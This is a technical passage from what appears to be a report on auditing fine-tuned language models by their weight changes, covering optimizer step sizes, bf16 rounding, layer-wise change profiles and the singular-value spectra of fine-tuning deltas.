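Momentum, the averaging in m, doesn't change this estimate because its two effects offset each other. With β₁ = 0.9 and purely random gradients, it reduces a typical step to about 0.23η, but it also makes neighboring steps tend to go the same way because they share most of their gradient history.

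The table gives the results of both formulas for base weights with a standard deviation of 0.02, as in the previous section's running example, and a constant learning rate.

| Learning rate | Steps | Total if steps cancel | Relative norm ε | Total if steps agree | Relative norm ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 400 | 0.00002 | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.02 |
| 0.00001 | 1,000 | 0.0003 | 0.016 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
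| 0.00002 | 3,000 | 0.0011 | 0.055 | 0.06 | 3 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 50 |

The last column is unrealistic for long runs because gradients don't keep the same sign for thousands of steps. As the model improves, the push in that direction weakens. But gradients aren't pure noise either. Suppose a weight's average gradient is a tenth as large as the gradient's random variation from batch to batch. After 1,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, the consistent part has moved the weight by about 0.001 and the random part by about 0.0003. The two are equal after 100 steps, so in shorter runs most of the change in such a weight is noise.

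The balance between signal and noise also depends on the training method. In *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B with AdamW, using either SFT or GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each answer relative to other answers to the same prompt. The squared norm of the average gradient, relative to the variance around it, was much lower for GRPO throughout training. By the arithmetic above, GRPO should produce a smaller delta than SFT even at the same learning rate and training length, though this experiment compared gradients, not finished deltas.

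Most developers also lower the learning rate as training proceeds. Compared with a constant rate, a linear decline to zero halves the total weight change if the steps all point the same way, and divides it by about 1.7 if they point in random directions and partly cancel.

### Weight decay and tokens that never appear

AdamW also shrinks every weight at each step, multiplying it by 1 − ηλ, where λ is the weight-decay coefficient. With λ = 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.00001, each step removes a millionth of the weight, and 1,000 steps remove 0.1 percent. For a weight of 0.02, that is 0.00002, far less than the 0.0003 from Adam steps that partly cancel. Decay matters more in long runs at high learning rates. With the same λ, 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.0001 would remove almost 10 percent of the weight.

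Decay is easiest to see in the input embeddings. If a token never appears in the fine-tuning data, its row of the embedding matrix is never used, so the row's gradient is always zero. Adam's gradient-based update is then also zero, and only decay changes the row. Decay shrinks all such rows by the same factor without changing their direction. If the developer set λ to zero, these rows stay exactly the same.

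The output head behaves differently. The model scores token j by multiplying its output row wⱼ with the final hidden vector h, and the softmax function converts all the scores into probabilities. For one prediction, the gradient for that row is

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial w_j}=(p_j-y_j)\,h$$

where pⱼ is the token's predicted probability and yⱼ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the rest. Since the softmax gives every token some probability, every row receives a gradient, including those of tokens that appear nowhere in the data. Their rows move away from the hidden vectors that the model produces, and Adam enlarges even small gradients to nearly full steps. The exception is tokens so improbable that their gradients fall below δ. A steady gradient of 10⁻⁹, for example, gives a step of about 0.09η. If a model uses one matrix for both embeddings and output head, as Gemma 3 does,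 all of its rows receive this gradient.

### Rounding in bf16

The gap between neighboring bf16 values doubles at every power of two and is always between 0.39 and 0.78 percent of the weight. Rounding erases a change unless it moves the weight more than halfway to the next value.

| Weight | Gap between neighboring values | Half the gap | Agreeing steps of 0.00001 needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0000076 | 0.0000038 | 1 |
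| 0.005 | 0.000031 | 0.000015 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 0.00012 | 0.00006 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.00024 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 0.0039 | 0.0020 | 196 |
| 1.2 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 | 391 |

The last column assumes that steps too small to change the bf16 weight still accumulate. In mixed-precision training they do, because the program keeps a float32 master copy of the weights, adds each step to that copy, and rounds to bf16 only for the model's computations. After seven steps of 0.00001 in the same direction, a weight near 0.02 changes in bf16 too. Pure bf16 training has no master copy. The program adds each step directly to the bf16 weight and rounds immediately, so a step of 0.00001 is lost and the next one starts from the same value. Even a thousand such steps, which would move a float32 master copy by 0.01, would leave the bf16 weight unchanged.

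*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) measured lost updates in models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. Every 100 steps, Singh counted the weights that a single step left unchanged. In SmolVLA runs with all trainable weights in bf16, 79 to 99 percent of updates disappeared at a learning rate of 0.0001, and 96 to 99.95 percent at 0.00001. With a float32 copy of the weights, at most 0.2 percent of weights stayed unchanged. At the lower learning rate, the float32 copy raised the success rate on a set of robot tasks from 0.1 to 49.3 percent.

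These losses also occur in language models and can mislead anyone who studies deltas. In Altaf's first fine-tuning runs, which kept the weights in bf16, between 77 and 98 percent of the weights never changed. Altaf concluded that the measured "update" was an artifact of rounding and repeated the runs with float32 weights. In the repeated runs, at most about one weight in 100,000 was unchanged.

Pure bf16 training leaves a recognizable pattern in which large weights stay identical to the base model while many smaller ones change. A step of 0.00001 can't change any weight larger than about 0.004, and roughly 85 percent of the weights in the running example are larger than that. If no step exceeds that size, those weights never change, however long the run lasts. Singh found evidence of this pattern in public checkpoints. Among 40 bf16 fine-tunes of SmolVLA with a stated learning rate of 0.0001,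 a median of 22 percent of the sampled weights were identical to the base. At that rate, 11.6 percent of the weights are too large for any step to change, and the identical share exceeded that figure in all 40 fine-tunes. In a model trained from scratch, only 0.1 percent matched.

Normalization gains are especially likely to look unchanged, because many lie near 1, where bf16 values are far apart. A gain of exactly 1 has neighbors at about 0.996 and 1.008. If 1,000 partly cancelling steps move it by a net 0.0003 in the float32 copy, it still rounds to 1 in the saved bf16 file. An auditor who finds identical gain vectors in the base and fine-tuned models can't tell whether the developer froze them or rounding removed small changes.

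Rounding hides slow weight decay in the same way. The 0.1 percent shrinkage from the earlier example is less than half the gap between any bf16 value and its neighbors, so embedding rows that only decayed would be identical to the base model's in the saved file. At that rate, no saved entry would change for nearly 2,000 steps.

When a weight does change, the file records the change only approximately. For weights near 0.02, rounding adds an error with a standard deviation of about 0.000035, which is 12 percent of a typical movement of 0.0003 but larger than a movement of 0.00002. This error resembles noise and adds many weak directions to the delta's spectrum. Altaf simulated the error for released models and concluded that, for Qwen2.5-1.5B and the DPO and RL stages of OLMo 2 1B, rounding may account for many of the directions counted as above the threshold.

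### How few weights change in one reinforcement learning step

Miahi and Belilovsky studied rounding as a way to reduce data transfer in distributed reinforcement learning, where one group of machines updates the model while another generates answers with it. The second group must regularly receive the new weights, which take up 14 GB for a model with 7 billion parameters. If few bf16 values have changed, the first group can send only those.

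The researchers trained five instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on competition mathematics problems. They used GRPO for 400 steps at a learning rate of 0.000003, with four random seeds and no weight decay. After each step, they compared every weight's bf16 value with the previous one. On average, about 99 percent were identical, and even the steps that changed the most weights left more than 98 percent unchanged. These runs used pure bf16, according to an appendix. In a separate test with float32 master weights, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the share unchanged per step stayed above 99.4 percent.

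About 99 percent of the gradients were nonzero. The researchers explain the sparse weight changes by absorption, in which a step is too small to move a weight to the next bf16 value. They put the typical threshold at 1/256 of the weight, so a step of 0.000003 should usually leave weights above about 0.00077 unchanged in bf16. Between 94.8 and 97.6 percent of the weights in the models they examined are larger than that. The measured sparsity is even higher, which they attribute to gradients that change sign and to master weights far from a rounding boundary. A weight of 0.01 would need about 13 steps in the same direction to cross a boundary.

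Two further results support this explanation. Sparsity fell when the researchers raised the learning rate. It also dipped during the first 20 steps of each run, as the learning rate rose from zero to its full value, and recovered as Adam's averages stabilized.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues also found that a higher learning rate largely removes sparsity, but they argue that precision amplifies sparsity rather than causing it. Their training software keeps optimizer states in float32, and separate runs from the same base model tended to change the same weights. The disagreement is partly about time span. Absorption explains a single step well, but over a whole run a float32 copy accumulates the small steps. Whether a weight ends up changed then also depends on how consistently its gradients have the same sign, which rounding can't explain.

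### Muon and the spectrum of an update

Adam treats each weight separately, but the newer optimizer Muon works on whole matrices. It takes a running average of the gradient, M = UΣVᵀ, and discards the singular values:

$$\Delta W_t=-\eta\,UV^{\top}$$

Muon's step has equal strength in every direction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, this gives it a stable rank of 4,096, four times the value for random noise. Its entries have a root-mean-square size of η/64, where η is the learning rate, so the Adam arithmetic doesn't apply to Muon unless the software rescales the steps.

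*Spectral Allocation* (2026) compares how optimizers distribute a step over the gradient's singular directions. The strongest directions dominate less with Adam than with plain gradient descent, but they still dominate. Muon puts several times as much into the weaker ones. The difference can persist in trained weights. In *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* (2026), pretraining small language models with AdamW sharply lowered the stable rank of their weights, while pretraining with Muon preserved it. Neither optimizer lowered it much in small vision models.

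Even if the singular values of each step are similar in size, those of the total weight change after fine-tuning may not be. If a few directions recur at every step and the others vary at random, the recurring ones grow in proportion to the number of steps, while the others grow only with its square root. A Muon fine-tune could therefore also have a few dominant directions, though probably weaker ones than an AdamW fine-tune on the same data. Reference AdamW fine-tunes may be a poor guide to the spectrum of a Muon fine-tune.

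Muon's equal treatment of all directions can also harm fine-tuning. When Fan and colleagues used it for GRPO on Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy on mathematics problems fell to near zero, while AdamW steadily improved it. They attribute the drop to Muon amplifying noisy directions, and their alternative, Pion, suppresses the weak ones. *Muon^p* (Dong and Sawin, 2026) instead raises the singular values to a power between 0 and 1, which preserves some of their differences, and reports better fine-tuning results on models with billions of parameters. An auditor who knows only that a developer used "a Muon variant" therefore can't predict how evenly the steps were spread across directions.

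### What the overall level of a profile reflects

The overall level of a delta profile depends mostly on the learning rate, the length of the run and the number format, so it is weak evidence of what the training was for. Adam largely divides out the size of the gradients, so a developer who mixes harmful examples into the data and keeps the same training settings should get a delta of about the same size.

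Developers can also reach similar results with very different learning rates and number formats. In *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training*, Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026) fine-tuned all 32 layers of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B on programming instructions. Their tuning method gave a learning rate of 0.0000076 with float32 master weights and 0.000061, eight times as high, with pure bf16. Both models solved 64.0 percent of the Python problems in the HumanEval benchmark. The bf16 run needs a higher rate because lowering the rate shrinks each step and also causes more steps to be lost to rounding.

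The size of a change also depends on how many layers the developer trains. Chen and colleagues found that with float32 master weights, the best learning rate is roughly inversely proportional to that number. Someone who trains only the last of 32 layers might therefore use about 32 times the learning rate for the full model. A large change confined to one layer may only mean that the developer wanted to save memory.

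Batch size has a similar effect. Three passes over 10,000 examples take 3,750 steps with batches of 8 and about 234 with batches of 128. At the same learning rate, the longer run would give a delta about four times as large if the steps point in unrelated directions, and 16 times as large if they all point the same way.

The size of the changes is more useful for checking a stated recipe. If a model card reports 1,000 AdamW steps at a learning rate of 0.00001, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, Miahi and Belilovsky's limit implies that no weight can have moved by more than about 0.014, plus small allowances for weight decay and rounding. If a weight near 0.02 has moved by 0.05, the stated recipe or base model is wrong, or someone changed the weights after training.

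## Where full fine-tuning changes a model

Full fine-tuning changes some layers and module types more than others. Researchers have measured these differences in released instruct models and in their own training runs. They agree on a few points and conflict on others, partly because they measure change in different ways.

### Eight instruct models and their bases

Wang compared eight base models with the instruct versions their developers released. The table gives the relative norm ε, averaged over the tensors in each block (layer) and then over all blocks, along with the range across blocks.

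| Model | Mean ε | ε across blocks | Cosine across blocks | Blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.006 | 0.004–0.01 | 0.999+ | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.011 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.999+ | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.015 | 0.01–0.02 | 0.999+ | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.999+ | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.045 | 0.04–0.05 | 0.998 | 24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.049 | 0.04–0.08 | 0.998–0.999 | 26 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.110 | 0.10–0.12 | 0.991–0.995 | 28 |
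| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.156 | 0.12–0.17 | 0.990–0.995 | 16 |

The amount of change varies far more between models than between blocks of the same model. Mean ε is 26 times as high in Llama-3.2-1B as in Mistral-7B-v0.3, but by these figures the most changed block in a model has at most about 2.5 times the ε of the least changed block. Almost every tensor changed. In Qwen2.5-7B, only two of 339 tensors stayed identical, both small bias vectors.

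The figures in this table seem to follow the usual definition, which divides by the base norm alone, although the Coder and Math figures discussed earlier suggested that Wang sometimes used a different denominator. For the attention weights in one block of Llama-3.1-8B, Wang gives a symmetric ratio of 0.0207, about half the table's 0.045, as expected if the table uses the usual definition.

Wang suggests that the Llama-3.2 models changed so much because of heavier RLHF, but this is a guess. The models also differ in architecture and training data, and Wang acknowledges that only controlled studies could separate these causes. Shiromani's stage-by-stage comparisons make the guess look doubtful, since they show that SFT changed the weights far more than DPO did. If Meta's training was at all similar, SFT accounts for most of the 0.156, and a higher learning rate or a longer run would be enough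 to explain it.

Model size may also matter. The smallest Qwen2.5 model changed three to four times as much as the two larger ones, and the two small Llama models changed more than the 8B model. Developers often train small models at higher learning rates, which would produce this pattern.

Successive releases in one family can differ even more. Mean ε was 0.140 for Mistral-7B-v0.1 and 0.006 for v0.3. It was 0.610 for the first 2B Gemma model and 0.049 for its successor. Llama-2-7B, at 0.052, was close to Llama-3.1-8B. The first Gemma's value is extreme for an instruct model and falls within the range Wang reports for the Coder and Math models. Wang gives no cosine for this model, so a rescaling of the weights or a mismatched base could also explain the value.

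Larger weight changes correlated with larger gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, at 0.82. Wang warns against drawing strong conclusions from eight models, and instruction tuning doesn't aim to raise MMLU scores.

### Attention, MLP and the output head

Averages over whole blocks hide differences between module types. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that instruction tuning changed the MLP matrices in Llama-3.2-3B more than the attention matrices, relative to their original size, and changed the gate projections most. Gate projections also ranked high in the Tibetan study described earlier, and matrix dimensions can't explain why they outranked the up projections, which have the same shape.

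Sun and colleagues also tested which of the changes are responsible for the new behavior. They copied the instruct model's weights for one attention head or one MLP neuron into the base model, gave it an instruction such as writing in capital letters, and measured how much this restored an internal signal associated with following that instruction. The neurons with the strongest effect were mostly in early layers. When the researchers copied the top 5 percent of heads and neurons together, the base model recovered a substantial part of the instruct model's performance on the selected tasks. They point out that the size of a weight change does not by itself show that the change is responsible for the new behavior.

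Within attention, the value and output projections tend to change more than the query and key projections. *TopoTuner* (2026), which proposes a method for training only some of a model's matrices, reports this for six-epoch fine-tunes of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Qwen3-8B-Base. Few query or key projections were near the top when each model's attention matrices were ranked by how much they changed. In Llama-3.1-8B, the key and value projections have the same shape, so matrix size can't explain the difference in how much they changed.

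There are exceptions. Wang computed a separate cosine for each tensor of Gemma-2-2B. The lowest cosine in the last 14 blocks was for the key projection in block 24, and the lowest in the first 12 blocks was for a down projection.

Changes to the output head vary even more between models. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) compares the tokens most strongly associated with each of this matrix's leading singular vectors in base and instruct models. In Gemma-2-2B, the token clusters for all 30 vectors stayed the same. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, several vectors associated with brackets and punctuation became associated with Turkish, Korean and English words after instruction tuning.

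Neither result measures the size of the delta. A matrix can change in many weak directions while its leading singular vectors stay the same, so the Gemma result doesn't establish that Google left the output head unchanged. In the Qwen model, some of the apparent restructuring could come from vectors with nearly equal singular values, which even a small delta can mix. Still, a profile that includes the output head could make these two models look different even if their transformer layers had changed in the same way.

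### How the choice of measure shapes a profile

Suppose fine-tuning changes every weight in a layer of Llama-3.1-8B by the same root-mean-square amount, 0.0003. A gate projection has 3.5 times as many entries as a query projection, so its delta has √3.5 = 1.87 times the norm:

| Part of the layer | Weights | Norm of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Key or value projection (1,024 × 4,096) | 4.2 million | 0.61 |
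| Query or output projection (4,096 × 4,096) | 16.8 million | 1.23 |
| Gate, up or down projection (4,096 × 14,336, or its transpose) | 58.7 million | 2.30 |
| All four attention projections | 41.9 million | 1.94 |
| All three MLP projections | 176.2 million | 3.98 |

No weight changed more than another on average, although the last column could suggest that fine-tuning concentrated on the MLP. If all the base weights have a standard deviation of 0.02, ε is 0.015 in every row and the apparent pattern disappears.

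Relative norms can vary between layers simply because the base weights differ in size. For example, a delta that gives an ε of 0.01 in an early-layer matrix with a standard deviation of 0.03 gives an ε of 0.02 in a late-layer matrix with a standard deviation of 0.015. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the norm of the combined query and key matrices is large in the first layer and falls with depth, while the norm of the combined value and output matrices gradually rises. The same absolute change in every layer would therefore tend to produce relative changes that rise with depth for queries and keys and fall for values and outputs. Similarly, the larger relative changes that Sun and colleagues found in MLP matrices could mean that those matrices had smaller weights to begin with.

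*TopoTuner* uses a third convention. It divides the change in each weight by that weight's original size, then averages the ratios:

$$d(W)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|W_{\text{tuned},i}-W_{\text{base},i}|}{|W_{\text{base},i}|}$$

Weights near zero strongly influence this measure. A change of 0.0003 is 1.5 percent of a weight of 0.02 but 3,000 percent of a weight of 0.00001, so the small weight counts as much as 2,000 typical ones. If the base weights are Gaussian and the changes don't depend on the size of the weights, the 1 percent of weights nearest zero contribute roughly 70 percent of the total in a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix. The ranking of value and output projections above query and key projections might differ if the measure included ε.

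Averages also depend on which weights they include. Gemma 2 has four normalization gains per block where Llama has two, and Wang's averages count each gain as much as a matrix. Suppose the seven matrices in a block have an ε of 0.015 and the gains, which start near 1, have an ε of 0.0003. The block average is then 0.012 for Llama and 0.010 for Gemma, even though their matrices changed equally. The attention-only norm that Zhao and colleagues use would cover less than a fifth of the weights in a Llama-3.1-8B layer, so it could rise with depth even if the same measure over the whole layer did not.

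### Whether later layers change more

The idea that fine-tuning mainly changes a model's last layers comes largely from studies of BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, according to Billa's *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026). Merchant and colleagues observed in 2020 that BERT's later layers changed more during fine-tuning, and Zhou and Srikumar extended the analysis in 2022. Durrani and colleagues found in 2021 that linguistic knowledge was spread across the layers of a pretrained model but concentrated in the lower ones after fine-tuning. These studies examined activations, the vectors a model computes as it processes text, rather than weights. Many developers nevertheless freeze the lower layers or give them smaller learning rates.

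Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern in weights. In OLMo 2 13B, their combined norm for attention is about 0.05 in the early layers, rises steadily after the midpoint and exceeds 0.10 in the last layer.

These changes are very small. The model's four attention projections are each 5,120 × 5,120, so a combined norm of 0.10 is a root-mean-square change of about 0.00001 per weight, no more than one full Adam step at a common fine-tuning learning rate. Altaf's cosine of 0.995 for the SFT version of OLMo 2 1B implies an ε of about 0.1, which is about 200 times the change here if the base weights have a standard deviation of 0.02. The curve probably comes from a light fine-tune that the researchers ran themselves, and a long SFT run may not show the same shape.

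The layers that change most aren't necessarily the best ones to train. When Zhao and colleagues applied LoRA to only one-fifth of OLMo 2 7B's layers, near the middle of the model, it solved 37.5 percent of the grade-school math problems in GSM8K, compared with 28 percent when they applied LoRA to every layer.

Among Wang's released models, Mistral and Qwen changed by similar amounts at every depth, while in Llama-3.2-1B the first and last blocks changed most. To see whether this mattered, Wang moved one block at a time from its instruct weights to its base weights and measured the loss on Wikipedia text along the way. In Llama-3.2-1B, moving the last block raised the loss by as much as 2.76, which multiplies perplexity by about 16. Moving the first block raised it by 0.15, and for the 14 blocks between them the loss stayed flat or fell. In the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B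 and two Qwen2.5 models, moving any single block raised the loss by at most 0.0062.

The figures for Gemma-2-2B conflict. In one appendix, ε peaks at 0.057 to 0.064 in blocks 5–14 and falls to 0.022 in the late blocks. In another, 1 minus the cosine rises almost steadily with depth and averages 0.00113 over the last 14 blocks. A single matrix with that cosine must have an ε of at least 0.048. The minimum for an average over the 11 tensors in a block is lower, about 0.03 given the lowest cosine Wang reports for those blocks, but still above 0.022. So it isn't clear whether Gemma's late blocks changed the most or the least.

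More consistent gradients would explain the larger changes in late layers better than stronger gradients would, because Adam largely divides out gradient size. The usual explanation, which Zhao and colleagues also suggest, is that late layers receive stronger gradients because the signal weakens as it travels back from the loss to the early layers.

Wang tested the simple version of the explanation on Gemma-2-2B by computing gradients for 12 short English texts. Gradient size relative to weight size peaked in the middle layers and was almost uncorrelated (−0.12) with how much each block's direction had changed. Google's training data might give a different result, but it isn't public.

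### Change in activations and change in weights

Billa ran the broadest test of the claim about later layers, with 240 fine-tuning runs on 15 models. The models include encoders such as BERT, which read a whole text at once, decoders such as GPT-2, which predict the next token, and two models that aren't transformers. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, but most of the runs used models with 110 to 350 million. Billa trained the models on sentences from Wikipedia with four or five objectives. Some objectives, such as predicting the next token, were close to the original pretraining. Others were contrastive, training the model to represent two versions of the same sentence similarly.

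Before and after each run, Billa fed the model 290 fixed inputs and recorded its activations at seven depths. The main measure was Procrustes distance, the difference that remains after rotating one set of activations to match the other as closely as possible. Billa then fitted a straight line to the seven distances. A positive slope means that activations changed more at depths closer to the output.

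The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs under standard training. The exception was a contrastive run on CodeGen, a small code model, with its normalization weights frozen. All 12 slopes were also positive in the larger OPT and Pythia models, although the models above 1.4 billion parameters were trained with LoRA.

The change is more sharply concentrated in some architectures than in others. By a second similarity measure, the final depth accounted for 98 to 100 percent of the total change in GPT-2 and OPT, 47 percent in Pythia and 41 percent in BERT-base.

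The count of 189 needs two qualifications. First, some of the runs were set up in ways that favored larger changes near the output. In one of the five standard setups, the learning rate fell by 5 percent with each layer toward the input, so the bottom layer of a 12-layer model trained at about 57 percent of the top layer's rate. In another, Billa froze the lower half of the layers. But the slopes were also positive when every layer had the same learning rate. Second, a positive slope doesn't mean that the distance rose steadily with depth. In one contrastive run on Pythia-160m, it was 0.13 at the shallowest depth, about 1.2 in the middle and 0.57 at the end.

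Billa then asked whether the slope merely reflects larger weight updates in later layers. After every AdamW step, an "equal-step" control rescaled the update U of each layer so that its size was exactly a thousandth of the layer's weights:

$$W_{\text{new}}=W+\frac{0.001\,\|W\|_F}{\|U\|_F}\,U$$

The control keeps the direction of each update but gives every layer the same relative step size. If larger steps in late layers fully explained the slope, it should disappear.

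It vanished in only some models. The table gives results for next-token prediction (for BERT, masked-word prediction), the objectives closest to ordinary language-model training. In a sequential block, the MLP receives the output of attention, while in a parallel block, attention and the MLP receive the same input and the model adds their outputs.

| Model | Block type | Standard slope | Equal-step slope |
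|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | sequential | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

Across all objectives, 13 of the 20 equal-step slopes in the five smaller models were positive. Sequential models had positive slopes in 10 of 12 cases. Billa counts two of eight for parallel models, but this omits a Pythia slope of 0.018 that a separate tally by objective includes. The difference between block types did not persist at larger sizes, where the parallel Pythia-1.4B had a steeper slope than the sequential OPT-1.3B.

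Six of the seven slopes that weren't positive came from contrastive objectives. Billa attributes this to the control itself, saying that early layers in decoders get almost no gradient from these objectives, so enlarging those layers' updates to the common size mostly adds noise. The control also changed the models much more than standard training did. In BERT-base, the distance at the shallowest depth rose from 0.066 to 0.292 for masked-word prediction, even though the equal-step run was only a third as long.

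An auditor can't infer a weight profile from these results, because changes in activations accumulate across layers. The activations at layer 12 reflect the weight changes in all 12 layers, while those at layer 1 reflect only the first (and the embeddings). If each layer adds an unrelated change of equal size to the residual stream, the total change after 12 layers is √12, or about 3.5, times the change after one. The actual growth also depends on how much later layers amplify or dampen earlier changes and on how large the stream becomes. But a rising activation profile can occur with a flat weight profile, and the equal-step runs that kept their slopes show that it doesn't require larger relative steps in late layers.

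The control doesn't guarantee equal final deltas either, since training steps may cancel more in one layer than in another. Billa reports activations rather than final weight deltas, and the experiments didn't include instruction tuning or RLHF.

### How much variation is ordinary

In these studies, full fine-tuning typically changes every layer, and the relative norm of the change is similar across layers. The MLP often changes somewhat more than attention, and the last layers often change more than average. None of the studies supports a rule that the change must increase with depth. A baseline has to allow for changes that are flat across layers, peak at both ends, as in Llama-3.2-1B, or possibly peak in the middle.

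For three models, Wang also reports the single most changed tensor in any block:

| Model | Mean ε | Largest ε of any tensor | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.016 | 0.029 | 1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.007 | 0.018 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.122 | 0.192 | 1.6 |

The means differ from those in the table of eight models, so the ratios are only approximate. By this standard, a matrix whose ε is ten times its model's mean would be very unusual. It could still have an innocent explanation, such as the developer freezing most layers or training a few at a higher learning rate.

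An auditor can infer much less from the overall level, because mean ε ranges from 0.006 to 0.610 in the instruct models that Wang measured, a hundredfold difference among releases from well-known developers. Dividing each profile by its own mean before comparing shapes removes much of this variation. Comparing against reference fine-tunes of the same base model is fairer still, because every ε then has the same denominator.

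## The spectrum of full fine-tuning changes

The singular values of the delta show whether a few directions dominate the change that full fine-tuning makes to a weight matrix. One can also compare the matrix's own singular values and vectors before and after training. These two analyses can give opposite impressions of the same fine-tune.

### How concentrated the delta is

In *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (2024), Biderman and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning of Llama 2 7B on code and mathematics. They measured a delta's rank as the number of directions needed to capture 90 percent of its energy, and found that full fine-tuning deltas had 10 to 100 times the rank of typical LoRA settings. According to Altaf, they also found that the spectrum of a fully tuned matrix looked like the base spectrum plus faint Gaussian noise, and concluded that it was not unusual.

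Altaf's newer measurements confirm the high rank but not the resemblance to noise. Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M on instructions with answers (SFT), on Wikipedia articles, on Python code, and on Wikipedia articles with their words shuffled. All runs used the same optimizer settings and made three passes over 1.75 to 1.9 million tokens. The table gives the share of energy in the strongest direction and the stable rank as a fraction of its maximum, both averaged over all attention and MLP matrices.

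| Matrix | Qwen: top direction | Qwen: stable rank | SmolLM2: top direction | SmolLM2: stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT delta | 4.2% | 0.097 | 8.3% | 0.025 |
| Wikipedia delta | 4.0% | 0.093 | 9.6% | 0.020 |
| Code delta | 3.8% | 0.094 | 5.5% | 0.034 |
| Scrambled-text delta | 9.0% | 0.042 | 21.0% | 0.009 |
| Base weights | 2.2% | 0.178 | 1.6% | 0.140 |
| Random matrix | 0.6% | 0.436 | 0.5% | 0.354 |

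In the first three rows, the strongest direction holds roughly 6 to 19 times as much energy as it would in a random matrix, but still less than 10 percent of the total. For a Qwen matrix with 896 directions, the 90 percent energy rank reported earlier means that about 485 directions are needed to capture 90 percent of the energy. Without its strongest direction, the Qwen SFT delta still has a stable rank of 0.126, compared with 0.440 for noise, so the concentration doesn't come from a single outlier.

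These averages combine matrices of different shapes, and shape alone affects how concentrated a random matrix looks. In pure noise, the strongest direction holds about 1.5 percent of the energy in a matrix the size of Qwen's narrow key and value projections (128 × 896), but only about 0.2 percent in one the size of its MLP matrices (896 × 4,864). Without a correction for shape, the key and value projections will tend to look the most concentrated, whatever the training did.

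When Altaf repeated runs with another seed and another sample of the data, the mean stable rank changed by no more than about 0.001. The kind of text mattered little in Qwen, where the first three deltas differ by at most 0.004, but it mattered more in SmolLM2. The number of steps had a larger effect. Python files are long, so the code runs took about 700 steps, compared with about 1,850 for SFT. Giving code as many steps as SFT raised Qwen's stable rank by 0.020. That run also used more than twice as much code, which may be why the delta spread over more directions, whereas repeating the same gradients for longer should have concentrated it. The base model mattered most, with a fourfold difference in stable rank between the two SFT deltas.

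Scrambled text produced the most concentrated deltas. This may be because it has no word order to learn, so every batch pushes the model toward the same few adjustments, such as relying on word frequency and ignoring context. These adjustments would add up over the run while other changes cancel. A low stable rank can therefore come from worthless data, and it isn't evidence of a narrow skill or a hidden behavior.

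Altaf found the same mix of a few strong directions and a long tail in 13 released pairs with up to 8 billion parameters, including instruct models and Qwen's mathematics and code specialists. The weakest part of the tail may contribute little to performance. Borodin, Krylova and colleagues (*Diffract*, 2026) continued pretraining OLMo 2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on mathematics, code and other text. They could drop up to half of the delta's singular values, smallest first, without a significant loss of quality. If those deltas had spectra like that of Altaf's Qwen SFT delta, the discarded half would hold just over a tenth of the energy.

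### Three accounts of the tuned matrix

The effective rank of a whole weight matrix barely changes when a delta is added, yet some researchers have taken an unchanged value as a sign that post-training is superficial. Altaf tested this inference by adding a random update of the same size as a real one. The effective rank again barely changed, even in a case where the model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60 to 5 percent.

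Comparing individual singular values and vectors gives more detail, but researchers who have done so disagree about how fine-tuning changes them. He and Cao (2026), in *Understanding Post-Training Structural Changes in Large Language Models*, divided each singular value of a tuned matrix by the one at the same position in the base matrix. They report that the ratio is almost the same in every layer and for all but the smallest values. The table shows the average ratio by module type, taken over the largest 90 percent of values. The reasoning models are R1 distillations, which DeepSeek made by fine-tuning existing models on long worked solutions from its R1 model.

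| Base model | Instruct version, all seven module types | Reasoning version, all but output projection | Reasoning version, output projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.902–0.908 | 0.951–0.972 | 1.355 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.902–0.910 | 0.974–0.985 | 1.380 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.995–0.998 | 0.990–1.004 | 1.411 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.999 | 0.986–0.994 | 1.395 |

For the instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, "near-uniform scaling" mostly means the singular values didn't change. Wang's mean ε for this Llama pair is 0.045, and a 0.4 percent shift in the singular values would account for less than 1 percent of the energy of a delta that size.

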